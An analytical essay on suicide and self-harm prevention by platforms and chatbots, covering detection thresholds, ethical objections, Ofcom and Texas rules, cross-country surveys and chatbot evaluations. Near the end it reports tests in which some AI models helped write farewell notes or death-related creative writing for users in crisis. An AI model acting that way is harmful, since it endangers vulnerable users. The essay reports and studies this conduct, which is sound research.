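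Engineers can change the balance by moving the threshold, the score above which the software flags someone. The middle row below is the original example, and the other two are equally hypothetical:

| Threshold | At risk and flagged | At risk and missed | Flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds 30 more people at risk and adds 900 mistaken flags, or 30 for each extra person found. Lowering it from medium to low finds 15 more people and adds 9,000 mistaken flags, or 600 for each. Someone willing to accept 100 mistaken flags to find one more person should choose the medium threshold, and someone willing to accept 1,000 should choose the low one. These two people may care equally about preventing suicide and disagree only about how bad a mistaken flag is.

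The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what follows it. Most people at risk do not die by suicide, and contact does not always help those who otherwise would. Suppose one in 20 of the people at risk would die without help, and contact prevents a quarter of those deaths. The medium threshold would then prevent one death (80 × 1/20 × 1/4) for every 1,000 mistaken flags. That is easy to justify if a flag only leads to a helpline notice, but much harder if it leads to an unwanted police visit.

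Police visits can do serious harm. Marks (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention*, warns of violent confrontations, needless confinement, stigma and even a higher risk of suicide. Kennedy and Ramirez cite cases Marks collected in which police used lethal force after someone's social media posts led a third party to request a check. Facebook did not request these checks, but in 2018 the *New York Times* reported that a police officer had made a woman undergo a mental health assessment after an alert from Facebook, although she repeatedly denied intending to harm herself. Where attempting suicide is a crime, an alert could also lead to prosecution.

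Human review reduces the number of unwanted visits. If reviewers dismissed 95 per cent of the mistaken flags in the original example and 5 per cent of the correct ones, 76 people at risk and 50 others would still be flagged. Reviewers would have read posts by about 1,000 people who were in no danger, and software would have scanned everyone's posts.

### Kennedy and Ramirez's objection

Kennedy and Ramirez deny that preventing a suicide is always a benefit. The dispute so far has been about the drawbacks of prevention, and everyone in it could agree that preventing a suicide is good. Kennedy and Ramirez start from what they call the Orthodox View among Western mental health practitioners, which holds that suicidal wishes result from mental illness, that illness makes the wishes irrational, and that others may therefore override them. As evidence of this view's influence, they note that the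 main American diagnostic manual lists suicidal thoughts as a symptom of depression but doesn't instruct clinicians to assess the person's reasons.

They reply first that people have different motives for wanting to die. Some judge that continuing to live would be against their own interests, as a terminally ill patient might. Others act for or against someone else, like a soldier who gives up his life to save his comrades. In rare cases, people want to express personal autonomy or an ultimate value. The soldier's case stretches the ordinary meaning of suicide, and no plausible prevention system would be designed to detect him, so the terminally ill patient matters more to the argument.

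Next, Kennedy and Ramirez propose that a wish is rational if the person can give reasons for it that a community would find intelligible, even if its members disagree. Many suicidal wishes fail this test. For example, someone may believe that a treatable disease is fatal, or that nobody cares about them when people do. But a patient who has tried every treatment for years may understand their situation well. Such a patient may also have symptoms of depression, but Kennedy and Ramirez argue that a diagnosis does not show that the illness caused the wish.

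They then consider what a platform would have to judge before it could justifiably intervene: whether a post is intelligible, whether the writer has a realistic view of their life, whether they are lucid and expressing their own will, and whether the wish to die fits their lasting values. Facebook's engineers had excluded information about the individual to protect privacy, so the system could not judge the last of these. Including that information would improve the assessment but make the surveillance more intrusive.

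Finally, Kennedy and Ramirez hold that defining risk, labelling the examples, choosing the features and deciding how to respond to a flag each involve a judgement about when suicide is irrational or wrong. A company that makes these design choices once for users all over the world therefore imposes one culture's view on everybody else. They conclude that algorithmic suicide prevention is largely unethical, although they consider preventing suicides that result from mental illness a laudable goal.

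The argument is much stronger against a forced visit than against a helpline notice. People can offer optional help without assuming that suicidal wishes are irrational and morally wrong, although Kennedy and Ramirez claim otherwise. A friend can offer to talk without deciding whether the wish is rational, and a person who has thought carefully about dying can ignore a phone number. Leaving everyone alone is not neutral either, since it means treating every suicidal wish as one to respect.

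A company setting a threshold also needs to know how many of the people it flags have a rational wish to die. Kennedy and Ramirez give no estimate, and they need only a few such cases to refute the claim that all suicidal wishes are irrational. Smith (2022), in *Suicide Risk Assessments*, also disputes the premise that suicide almost always results from mental illness, while D'Hotman and colleagues state that most people who die by suicide have a mental illness. Both claims can be true, and neither shows how many people with mental illness are capable of deciding for themselves.

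### Attitudes and laws in different countries

Kennedy and Ramirez support their claim that cultures disagree about suicide prevention mainly with a 2014 study by Kristen Kim and Jong-Ik Park, which compared college students in South Korea and the United States. The Korean students tended to think that suicide was predictable and that people told others of their intentions, which implies that prevention is possible. They also tended to say that people have no right to prevent suicide. Kim and Park suggested that this attitude might hinder prevention.

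This is a real disagreement about ends, but the evidence for it is thin. Kennedy and Ramirez claim that "many Koreans" think prevention is wrong, but they base this on students, who don't represent the whole country. They also cite a 2002 article that describes suicide in Japan as acceptable when a person uses it to take responsibility for their actions, and infer that a post that would justify intervention in America might not justify it in Japan. Yet Japan passed a national law on suicide prevention in 2006, and South Korea passed one in 2011. These laws don't represent every citizen's view, but they make it hard to treat prevention as a purely Western aim.

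Surveys that cover more countries suggest that people judge suicide and euthanasia differently. Respondents to the World Values Survey rate each separately on a scale from never to always justifiable. Suicide gets low ratings in most countries, while acceptance of euthanasia varies more and is fairly high in much of western Europe. Opinion also varies within countries. In a study of Californians that Kennedy and Ramirez cite, 75.6 per cent of non-Hispanic white respondents and 59.6 per cent of African Americans supported physician-assisted death.

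Laws differ in the same way. The Netherlands, Belgium, Canada, New Zealand, all six Australian states and a growing number of US states permit some form of assisted dying, and many other countries prohibit it. Most of the US and Australian laws require a terminal illness. Dutch and Belgian law can also allow it for psychiatric suffering. Canada's parliament has more than once postponed extending its law to people whose only condition is a mental illness.

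These assisted dying laws support Kennedy and Ramirez's claim that whole communities can make sense of some wishes to die. They also require doctors to confirm that the patient is competent, informed and acting voluntarily, often with a second opinion or a waiting period. A legislature can therefore accept assisted dying and still want someone to check on a person who posts about suicide late at night, because nobody has yet confirmed any of this about that person.

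### The case for intervening

D'Hotman and colleagues defend limited intrusions on privacy for four reasons. Severe mental illness or youth can reduce a person's ability to make decisions, so protecting them now preserves that ability for later. Social media can reach people who lack access to doctors or avoid them because of stigma. The public may accept a small loss of privacy to save lives. And companies already have these tools, so experts should help make them safe.

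The last reason supports regulating the tools but does not show that anyone should use them. The third depends on evidence about public opinion, and D'Hotman and colleagues offer only a review of 15 studies that found support for using social media in research for the public good. The first two reasons are stronger because they answer Kennedy and Ramirez by appealing to the autonomy of the person in crisis, not only to the value of keeping that person alive.

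D'Hotman and colleagues add that the response should be proportionate to the risk and the least restrictive that could work. A company can use a low threshold for showing a helpline number and a very high one for calling the police. Using two thresholds removes much of the conflict over where to set a single one, though people may still disagree about the higher one. D'Hotman and colleagues also think companies should be allowed to keep using these tools only if independent reviewers find that they work. They consider the tools more problematic when private companies use them than when doctors do, partly because patients can consent, whereas Facebook did not let its users opt out.

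Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, consider only people whose suicidal thoughts have a pathological cause, leaving aside rational suicide. They regard some intervention as legitimate because such a crisis already restricts a person's autonomy. To examine who may intervene, they imagine a maintenance company whose safety cameras sometimes happen to show a person in danger. The company must call the emergency services when it sees someone in danger, but it has no duty to install better cameras or run its own rescue service. If it did so, it would be entering a sensitive area without the confidentiality rules that bind rescue workers.

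Halsband and Heinrichs conclude that Facebook has no duty to scan posts and deserves no special moral credit for doing so, but that it may continue if outsiders can evaluate the system and its reviewers are bound by confidentiality. They criticise the EU's exclusion of the system as all-or-nothing, and argue that governments have a duty to create conditions in which such tools can operate ethically. D'Hotman and colleagues ask more of Facebook, arguing that it should share its methods even if they have commercial value. They invoke a duty of easy rescue, the principle that anyone who can save a life with reasonably little sacrifice must do so.

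Limiting the aim to pathological cases avoids the philosophical objection but is difficult in practice, because the classifier has no label for the cause of suicidal thoughts. Facebook's reviewers judged whether a post expressed such thoughts, and a short post will seldom show whether an illness produced them.

### How often crises pass

Medical evidence can help show whether most suicidal crises pass. If they do, a brief intervention does much less harm to a person with a settled wish to die than inaction does to a person in a temporary crisis. In 2002 David Owens, Judith Horrocks and Allan House reviewed 90 studies that followed people after hospital treatment for self-harm. In the typical study, 16 per cent had harmed themselves again within a year and 2 per cent had died by suicide. After more than nine years, about 7 per cent had died by suicide. The great majority survived, but their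 risk remained far above that of the general population.

Crises can also develop very fast. In a study published in 2009, Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt. Nearly half reported that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of suicide on that occasion and attempting it.

This evidence supports delay and counts against treating a single statement as a settled decision. It is a limited defence of Facebook's system, because the patients had reached a hospital and people who post online may differ from them. Many had received treatment, so the studies cannot show what would have happened without it. Survival also does not prove that the wish to die had gone. If some crises last only minutes, software that waits for comments from friends and then for a human reviewer will often be too late.

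Kennedy and Ramirez anticipate the reply that it is "better to be safe than sorry". They argue that a designer whose interests conflict with a user's may steer the user's behaviour only if the designer is open about it and outsiders can monitor it. Facebook could meet much of that objection by publishing its criteria and results. But openness would not justify confining someone for days, which is a far greater imposition than a phone call or a short conversation.

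### Whether a narrower aim restores agreement

Preventing impulsive deaths is one narrower aim. Someone who supports assisted dying can readily accept it, since assisted-dying laws are meant for lasting and considered wishes. Someone who opposes all suicide can accept it too, though they would want to do more. Impulsiveness is hard to measure, because a post does not show how long its writer has been considering suicide, and some of the most impulsive people will post nothing. Even without knowing which users are impulsive, a company could limit itself to responses that delay an attempt and leave the longer-term decision to the person and their doctors.

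People agree more widely about protecting minors. D'Hotman and colleagues list being under 18 as a reason for reduced agency, and assisted-dying laws usually exclude children, with exceptions in the Netherlands and Belgium. In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents who use its supervision tools if a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Employees review every flagged conversation before an alert is sent. Meta has openly chosen a low threshold, so it alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary.

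People who want to protect teenagers can still object to telling their parents. An alert will bring help quickly in many families, but it could make things worse for a teenager whose distress comes from conflict at home. Teenagers who know about the alerts may also stop confiding in the chatbot. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely, supported Meta's policy, saying that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be in danger. Meta has not published figures on how often the alerts are right or what happens afterward.

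Asking users for consent in advance would answer much of the objection from autonomy. *Social Media Suicide Watch* (Prothro, 2025) proposes a design that alerts users themselves, helps them make a safety plan, and shares their data only if they have opted in. While well, an adult could agree to let the system contact a chosen friend in a crisis, which would follow that person's values rather than the company's. But many of the people at risk will never sign up, so an opt-in system would miss them. D'Hotman and colleagues therefore favour an opt-out system, since the main benefit of scanning social media is to reach people who do not seek help.

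Governments can also use the data without identifying anyone. In 2018 the Public Health Agency of Canada announced a pilot with the company Advanced Symbolics to predict regional suicide rates from anonymised social media posts, so that it could direct services where they were needed. Kennedy and Ramirez object to this too, because someone still has to define suicidal behaviour and assume that it should be prevented. But opening a clinic does not override anyone's decision, and people who reject the Orthodox View can still support it for the sake of those who want help.

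## Self-harm posts and one set of rules for many countries

Facebook's detection software treats a post as evidence about the person who wrote it. Social media companies also have to consider how the post might affect readers. Showing people less self-harm content is a harder objective to define than it looks, because someone has to decide which kinds of post a feed should contain less of. Hardly anyone defends a post that urges a stranger to hurt themselves, but people also share photographs that happen to show old scars, describe how they recovered, comfort each other on a bad night, and make dark jokes about their own past.

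Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* that therapeutic posts about self-harm can be hard to tell from posts that promote it. They interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts in fields such as moderation policy and mental health, and listed eight factors that affect how severe an online harm seems, including intent, urgency and the vulnerability of those affected. Software that labels posts has to guess most of these from words and pictures.

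A filter can therefore look successful while removing the wrong posts. Suppose a site has 1,000 posts about self-harm, of which 200 encourage it and 800 offer support or describe recovery. A narrow filter removes 180 of the posts that encourage self-harm and 160 of the others, for a total of 340. A broad filter removes 190 and 480, for a total of 670. If the company counts only the number of self-harm posts removed, the broad filter looks almost twice as good. But it removes 10 more posts that encourage self-harm and 320 more that offer support or describe recovery.

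### Instagram's rules since 2019

Before 2019, Instagram banned posts that encouraged self-harm but let people show or discuss their own, because experts had told the company that doing so could help people get support. In January 2019, the father of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had died in 2017, said publicly that he held Instagram partly responsible. British ministers threatened new laws. In 2022, a coroner concluded that online material had contributed more than minimally to her death.

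In February 2019 Instagram said it would remove all graphic images of self-harm. It would keep other images, such as those of healed scars, but stop recommending them or showing them in search results. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained that the company did not want to stigmatise or isolate people in distress. In October Instagram extended the ban to drawings, memes and scenes from films and comics. By then it had acted on more than 834,000 posts in three months, though this figure does not measure the effect on anyone's health.

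Meta went further in 2024 and stopped showing teenagers posts about the writer's own struggle with self-harm, even posts by friends. The company said such stories were important and could reduce stigma, but judged that they were not suitable for all young people. Five years earlier, Instagram's rules had allowed these posts for the sake of the people writing them.

### What the posts do to people who see them

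In 2019 Florian Arendt, Sebastian Scherr and Daniel Romer published a study that surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 twice, a month apart. Around four in ten had seen self-harm on Instagram, most of them by accident. Those who had seen it by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts in the second. This is better evidence than a single survey, but it does not prove that the images were the cause. Feeds show people more of what they linger on, so someone whose mood is already getting worse may see more self-harm images.

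A 2023 review led by Karolina Susi covered 15 studies of self-harm images online. All of them found harmful effects, such as stronger urges to self-harm, competition over severity and escalation. Nine also found benefits, including social connection and encouragement to recover. The same image can harm or help, depending on who sees it and when.

Anna Lavis and Rachel Winter studied self-harm communities on Twitter, Reddit and Instagram and interviewed some of the people who used them. They reported in 2020 that people generally came because they were already harming themselves and wanted support they could not find elsewhere. This finding weakens the idea that posts simply spread self-harm to people who weren't already doing it, but it doesn't show that the support worked, since people can value a community that also prolongs their self-harm.

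The evidence for stories of recovery is better. A 2022 meta-analysis of randomised trials, led by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, found that media stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. Most of these stories were carefully prepared, so the result may not apply to a teenager's post and the comments beneath it.

### What the Online Safety Act requires

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 treats adults and children differently. Platforms must protect everyone from illegal content, including posts that intentionally encourage or assist serious self-harm. In December 2025 the government made this a "priority offence". According to Ofcom's *Protecting people online from self-harm content and cyberflashing* (2026), platforms must assess the risk of such offences in advance and remove the content quickly once they know of it. The Act's "legal but harmful"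 scheme, as Fenwick (2026) calls it, applies only to under-18s. Its strictest category covers pornography and content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for" suicide, self-injury or eating disorders.

The communications regulator, Ofcom, had to turn those verbs into something a moderator could apply. In Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), "encourages" covers anything that could make others more likely to consider self-harm, and "promotes" covers anything that glamourises, glorifies, romanticises or normalises it. The person posting need not intend either. The guidance includes examples on both sides of the line:

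| Subject | Harmful to children | Generally acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Wounds shown without appropriate context | Healed scars that are not the focus |
| Personal experience | Accounts of how someone harmed themselves | Accounts without such detail |
| Coping | Poems or stories that present self-harm as a healthy response | Ways to delay or resist an urge |
| Recovery | Advice to switch to "less extreme" self-harm | Discussing recovery or asking for support |

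Ofcom's examples for self-harm do not include jokes, so a moderator has to decide whether a joke normalises self-harm or helps its writer cope. Art is not exempt, and a sincere recovery post can count as harmful if it contains too much detail. Other users can also make a harmless one dangerous by flooding it with comments.

Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material* (2025) recommends that ranking algorithms exclude from children's feeds any content that is "likely" to be suicide or self-harm content. This is a constraint rather than a negative weight, but each company must still set a threshold for "likely", with the same trade-off between missed cases and false positives as in detecting people at risk. Platforms that allow such content for adults should also check users' ages. A company may depart from the recommendations if it can meet its legal duties another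 way. If it fails to meet those duties, Ofcom can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

Wadsworth's doctoral thesis, *‘Care’ Beyond Reducing Harm*, is based partly on interviews with people who had self-harmed and viewed related posts. Wadsworth objects that policy allows only stories of recovery, so people with other experiences lose a place to describe them. Platforms still need moderation, Wadsworth accepts, but a post associated with more self-harm may also let someone express pain without fearing the consequences offline. Wadsworth therefore proposes replacing the duty to reduce self-harm with a principle of care.

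That proposal rejects the shared objective, and many people who work in prevention would refuse the tradeoff because the risk of suicide rises so much after self-harm. The complaint is also too strong as a description of Ofcom's guidance. Ofcom accepts posts about lived experience even if the writer has not recovered, provided they avoid detail and encouragement, and says that children need to be able to share content about their mental health. The complaint fits Meta better, because Meta hides many personal stories from teenagers that Ofcom would let them see. A company that fears a fine has good reason to hide a whole subject, since that is easier than judging each post.

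In October 2026 Ofcom recommended adding "depression content" to the Act's second category, "priority content", from which platforms must protect children in the age groups at risk. Baker (2026), of the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, objected that the definition includes glamourising or romanticising "hopelessness or despair", and illustrated the point with *The Death of Chatterton*, a famous Victorian painting of a young poet. Baker wrongly called the proposal a new "priority offence", as posting such content would not be a crime. But the worry about art is reasonable, because much poetry and music could fit that wording.

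### Whether children see less of it

The children's duties took effect in July 2025. Ofcom's first statutory report on harmful content covered the first nine months and found no significant change in the share of children who encountered such content (summarised in EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content*, 2026). CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds encountered harmful content of any kind in a four-week period. Our Safer Schools (2026), a British safeguarding programme, reports that exposure to suicide and self-harm content stayed level or rose. It adds that 35 per cent of children had come across harmful content while scrolling through feeds and only 1 per cent by searching for it.

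These figures are disappointing, but they cannot show that the feed rule failed. They measure how many children saw something harmful, not how often, so a child who used to see fifty such posts and now sees one still counts. Harmful content can also reach children outside their feeds. Lisbon Council's *Functionalities linked to exposure of harmful content* reports from the same research that exposure through comments rose from 14 to 21 per cent, while exposure through feeds was fairly stable.

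Users can also get around a filter. In 2016 Stevie Chancellor and colleagues found that after Instagram restricted hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders, users invented misspelled versions. Posts under these drew more engagement and contained more signs of distress, though researchers cannot tell from posts how many other people gave up. Ofcom research described in STV News' *Search engines can be one-click gateways to harmful content, Ofcom warns* found that coded phrases returned more harmful results than ordinary ones on five search engines. Enforcement can be weak even when users don't use coded language. In 2024 the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar set up a private Instagram network, shared 85 pieces of self-harm content of increasing severity over a month, and reported that Instagram removed none of them.

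Removing posts can harm the people who posted them. Scheuerman and colleagues cite research in which people trying to recover from self-harm or eating disorders often had bad experiences when platforms moderated their posts. None of this evidence measures whether removal reduces self-harm, which is the outcome people agreed on. Ofcom responds to concerns about over-removal by saying that platforms should train moderators, consider context and leave genuine support available. These instructions are sensible but expensive to follow for millions of posts.

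Ofcom is now putting more pressure on the largest companies. In March 2026 it asked TikTok and YouTube how they would make their feeds safer, and both said their feeds were already safe. Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), announced on 6 October, also covers Meta's assessment of risks to children. Another EconoTimes report (2026) mentions an existing investigation into TikTok's child safety measures. Enforcing the rules against smaller foreign sites is harder. Oliver Griffiths (2026), who leads Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in a letter that Ofcom cannot have a site blocked just for failing to pay a fine.

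The government is also preparing to ban under-16s from social media, as Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) notes. Companies would then not have to decide which self-harm posts to show younger teenagers, but those teenagers would lose access to posts that offer support as well as posts that encourage self-harm.

### Nearly the same words in Texas

In 2023 Texas passed a law with wording much like Britain's. It required large platforms to prevent minors from seeing content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, among other things. In August 2024 a federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked that requirement while a legal challenge continued. He found that it restricted speech because of its content and probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He noted that a teenager could read the philosopher Peter Singer's defence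 of physician-assisted suicide in an online book but might not be able to watch Singer's lectures on YouTube.

Ofcom lists debate about assisted dying as acceptable, so clearer guidance might have settled that example, but not the constitutional objection. European human rights law lets a government restrict speech if the restriction is lawful, has a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society, whereas American courts are much more suspicious of any law that singles out speech on a particular subject. Texas and Britain wanted to protect children from the same thing but disagreed over whether the state may require that protection. But the First Amendment does not bind private companies, so Instagram can still apply its own rules in Texas.

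### How people in eight countries ranked harmful posts

A company that writes one set of rules for the world also needs to know whether its users agree about what is harmful. For *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 adult Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person rated a random 33 of 66 types of harmful content, so each type received about 100 ratings in each country.

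For each type, participants imagined seeing an example on Facebook. They then said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content. They could enter any amount in their own currency. The researchers capped the most extreme answers and rescaled the rest so that each person's lowest answer became 0 and their highest 550,000. Someone whose answers ran from 0 to 100 dollars therefore had as much influence as someone whose answers ran from 0 to 1,000. The severity of a type was the average of its mean fine score and its mean spending score.

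In every country, severity rose faster and faster towards the top of the list, roughly following an exponential curve:

severity = A × e^(kx)

Here x is a type's position, from 1 for the least severe to 66 for the most, A sets the starting level and k sets the rate of growth. In the United States k was 0.029, so each step up the list added about 3 per cent. In India it was 0.015, or about 1.5 per cent a step. American participants rated images of child exploitation almost 15 times as severe as clickbait. When the same people rated how upsetting each type was on a five-point scale, the ratio was only 1.9, and the curve was close to a straight line. A company that set its priorities from the five-point scale would badly underestimate how much more severe people consider the worst content to be.

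People in the eight countries shared the shape of the curve but differed over what belonged where. The table shows the median position of three groups of content, this time with 1 as the most severe:

| Country | Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | Self-harm | Platform abuse and spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 16 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
| Turkey | 9 | 28.5 | 61.5 |
| United States | 5.5 | 30 | 59.5 |
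| Brazil | 9 | 31 | 59.5 |
| Egypt | 18.5 | 31.5 | 61.5 |
| Philippines | 9 | 33 | 57.5 |
| India | 13 | 36.5 | 57.5 |
| Vietnam | 18 | 40.5 | 56.5 |

Every country ranked self-harm content as a group somewhere near the middle for severity, but countries disagreed more sharply about particular kinds of it. Ranks for depictions of self-injury differed by 45 places between the country that ranked them most severe and the one that ranked them least severe, which tied for the largest gap in the survey. The gap was 38 places for promotion of eating disorders, 34 for depictions of suicide, and only one for clickbait. Participants in Egypt were among those who ranked depictions of self-injury as less severe, while those in Turkey ranked promotion of eating disorders as more severe than others did.

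Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Types ten places apart on the Indian curve differ in severity by only about 16 per cent, and with 100 ratings per type, chance could easily change the order in the middle of the list. Focusing on the largest gap among eight countries also overstates the typical gap. The rankings of any two countries had a correlation of at least 0.63 (1 would mean the same order), so people agreed more than the extreme cases suggest.

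A fine is also an odd measure for self-harm. Someone might think a picture of a person's own injury is dangerous for others, yet want to help the person who posted it rather than fine them. The question about removal partly corrects for this, but averaging the answers about fines and removal hides the difference between them. The categories came from American companies' rules, and Jiang and colleagues warn that translation may not capture how people elsewhere understand a harm. They did not ask people why they gave their answers, and they caution against explaining the results by national stereotypes.

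They favour adapting rules to each country, perhaps by grouping countries with similar views, but accept that one rule may suit harms everyone condemns and that a popular local norm can be wrong. Their own results show a difficulty with grouping, because Indonesia and Vietnam had similar overall rankings and formed one group, yet were at opposite ends for self-harm.

### Disagreement about remedies

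Users in different countries also want platforms to respond differently to harmful posts. In *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts* (2023), Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues surveyed 3,993 people in 13 countries and a group of Caribbean states, which they counted as a fourteenth country. They asked about four kinds of harassment, including malicious rumours and sexual photographs shared without consent. Participants rated seven remedies from 1 to 5. Removing the content had the highest average rating, at 4.18, followed by banning the offender at 4.07. Paying the victim had the lowest, at 3.16.

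People in most of the other countries were keener than Americans on payment, public apologies and revealing the offender's identity. For three of the four kinds of harassment, they were less keen on removing content, labelling it or banning users, the tools platforms mostly use. The researchers recruited participants differently in different places and advise caution in comparing any two countries.

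These preferences do not apply directly to self-harm. Harassment has an offender and a victim, but the person who posts about self-harm may be the one in most danger, and revealing their identity could make things worse. The study does suggest that a global rule can fail even where people agree about the harm, because they disagree about how a platform should respond. Separate national rules would help only a little, because people within each country also disagreed a great deal about the response. Country predicted people's preferences better than any other characteristic the researchers tested, but all the characteristics together explained at most 15 per cent of the variation.

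## How chatbots should answer people at risk of self-harm

Unlike a social media feed, which selects posts that people have written, a chatbot writes its own reply, sometimes to a person who has told nobody else how they feel. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they can't see the point of carrying on. One clinician would want it to give the number of a crisis line at once, another would want it to ask what has happened and keep the person talking, and a third would want it to say first that it is only software. All three want the person to be safe, but a company training a chatbot has to decide which reply to reward.

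### OpenAI's training targets

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how the company decides which replies ChatGPT should give. Staff list the kinds of harm that could occur and measure how often they do. They then write guides, which they call taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the replies the model should and should not give. Outside experts review the definitions, engineers train the model towards the desired replies, and staff measure again. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the work that OpenAI announced in October 2025. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated different models' replies, and others gave general advice.

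OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this implies around 1.2 million people a week. The company warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the estimate a lot.

It reported three improvements in how the model replied to people at risk:

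| Replies measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | About 65% fewer replies that fell short of the guides |
| 630 difficult cases that clinicians rated | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer undesired replies |
| Over 1,000 difficult test conversations that software scored | GPT-5 in August 2025 | 91% met the guides, up from 77% |

The first result, a 65 per cent fall in failures, lacks a starting rate, so failures could have gone from 10 per cent of replies to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. The third is easier to interpret because it gives both rates, 23 per cent before and 9 per cent after. But OpenAI chose those test conversations because earlier models handled them badly, so these rates do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports that on another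 difficult test, about self-harm instructions, the share of replies without forbidden content rose from 80.5 to 89 per cent.

Each of these figures measures how well replies followed OpenAI's own policy or what clinicians thought of the replies. None measures whether fewer users harmed themselves, so the case for the policy depends heavily on the clinicians' judgement.

### What clinicians' disagreement means for a target

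OpenAI also reported that clinicians who rated the same reply agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance. If two clinicians each called 80 per cent of replies desirable but chose them at random, they would still agree on about 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

At this rate of agreement, a model that copied one clinician's judgement perfectly would satisfy a colleague only about three times in four. A model that learned the majority view could do better. Suppose each clinician independently gives the profession's usual verdict 85 per cent of the time. Any two will then agree about 74.5 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), which is within OpenAI's range. A model that always gave the usual verdict would match any one clinician 85 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among three clinicians would find that verdict 94 per cent of the time. If the disagreement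 were random error like this, OpenAI could solve most of the problem by hiring more raters.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found that much of the disagreement among three psychiatrists rating chatbot replies was not random. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists scored 360 replies on eight qualities. The reliability of their scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

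In interviews, the first psychiatrist said the main question was whether a reply could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third stressed the user's culture and circumstances. They differed most over whether a reply was clear enough about the chatbot's limits. The third gave 92 per cent of replies 2 out of 5, because hardly any told users outright that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if a reply didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the first gave a reply 4, the third nearly always gave it 2. A model trained on the average of 3 would learn a standard that none of the three psychiatrists holds.

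Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession. Raters can also agree much more when they use a more specific rubric, or written list of scoring criteria. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of a safety test called VERA-MH, clinicians who shared a rubric reached a reliability of 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.70. But raters can also agree because the rubric's writers have already settled the dispute. If the rubric requires every reply to state that the chatbot is not a professional, the first and third psychiatrists will give the same scores and still disagree about whether the statement helps.

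### Risk that builds up over a conversation

A request that looks harmless can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use such signs and adding "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50 per cent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, they improved by 39 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The company gave no starting rates.

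OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The notes' average score for factual accuracy was 4.34 out of 5, so some probably contained mistakes. A person who wants ChatGPT to detect danger may still object to a company keeping notes on their crises.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a larger independent test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide and connected users with human support more often than older models. They did worse when the danger appeared in a request for help with a task. Many helped with creative writing even when details suggested it was about the user's own death, and a few helped write farewell notes. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports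 a similar pattern in 300 role plays that clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. Leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

### What DistressBench measured

A good reply does more than avoid danger. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations whose user messages came from clinicians and crisis counsellors. For each conversation, an AI model drafted a rubric from a clinician's notes, and the clinician rewrote most of it. Every criterion had a weight from 1 to 20, and three AI judges voted on whether a reply met it. A reply's score was the share of the total weight it earned.

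A clinician's rubric might give 15 points for recognising the danger, 18 for naming a crisis line, 10 for suggesting a way to calm down and 7 for not lecturing. A reply that does everything except name a crisis line would earn 32 of 50 points, or 64 per cent. If the clinician had given the crisis line only 5 points, the same reply would earn 32 of 37, or 86 per cent. Scores therefore depend on clinicians' priorities, just as the order of a feed depends on the weights engineers choose.

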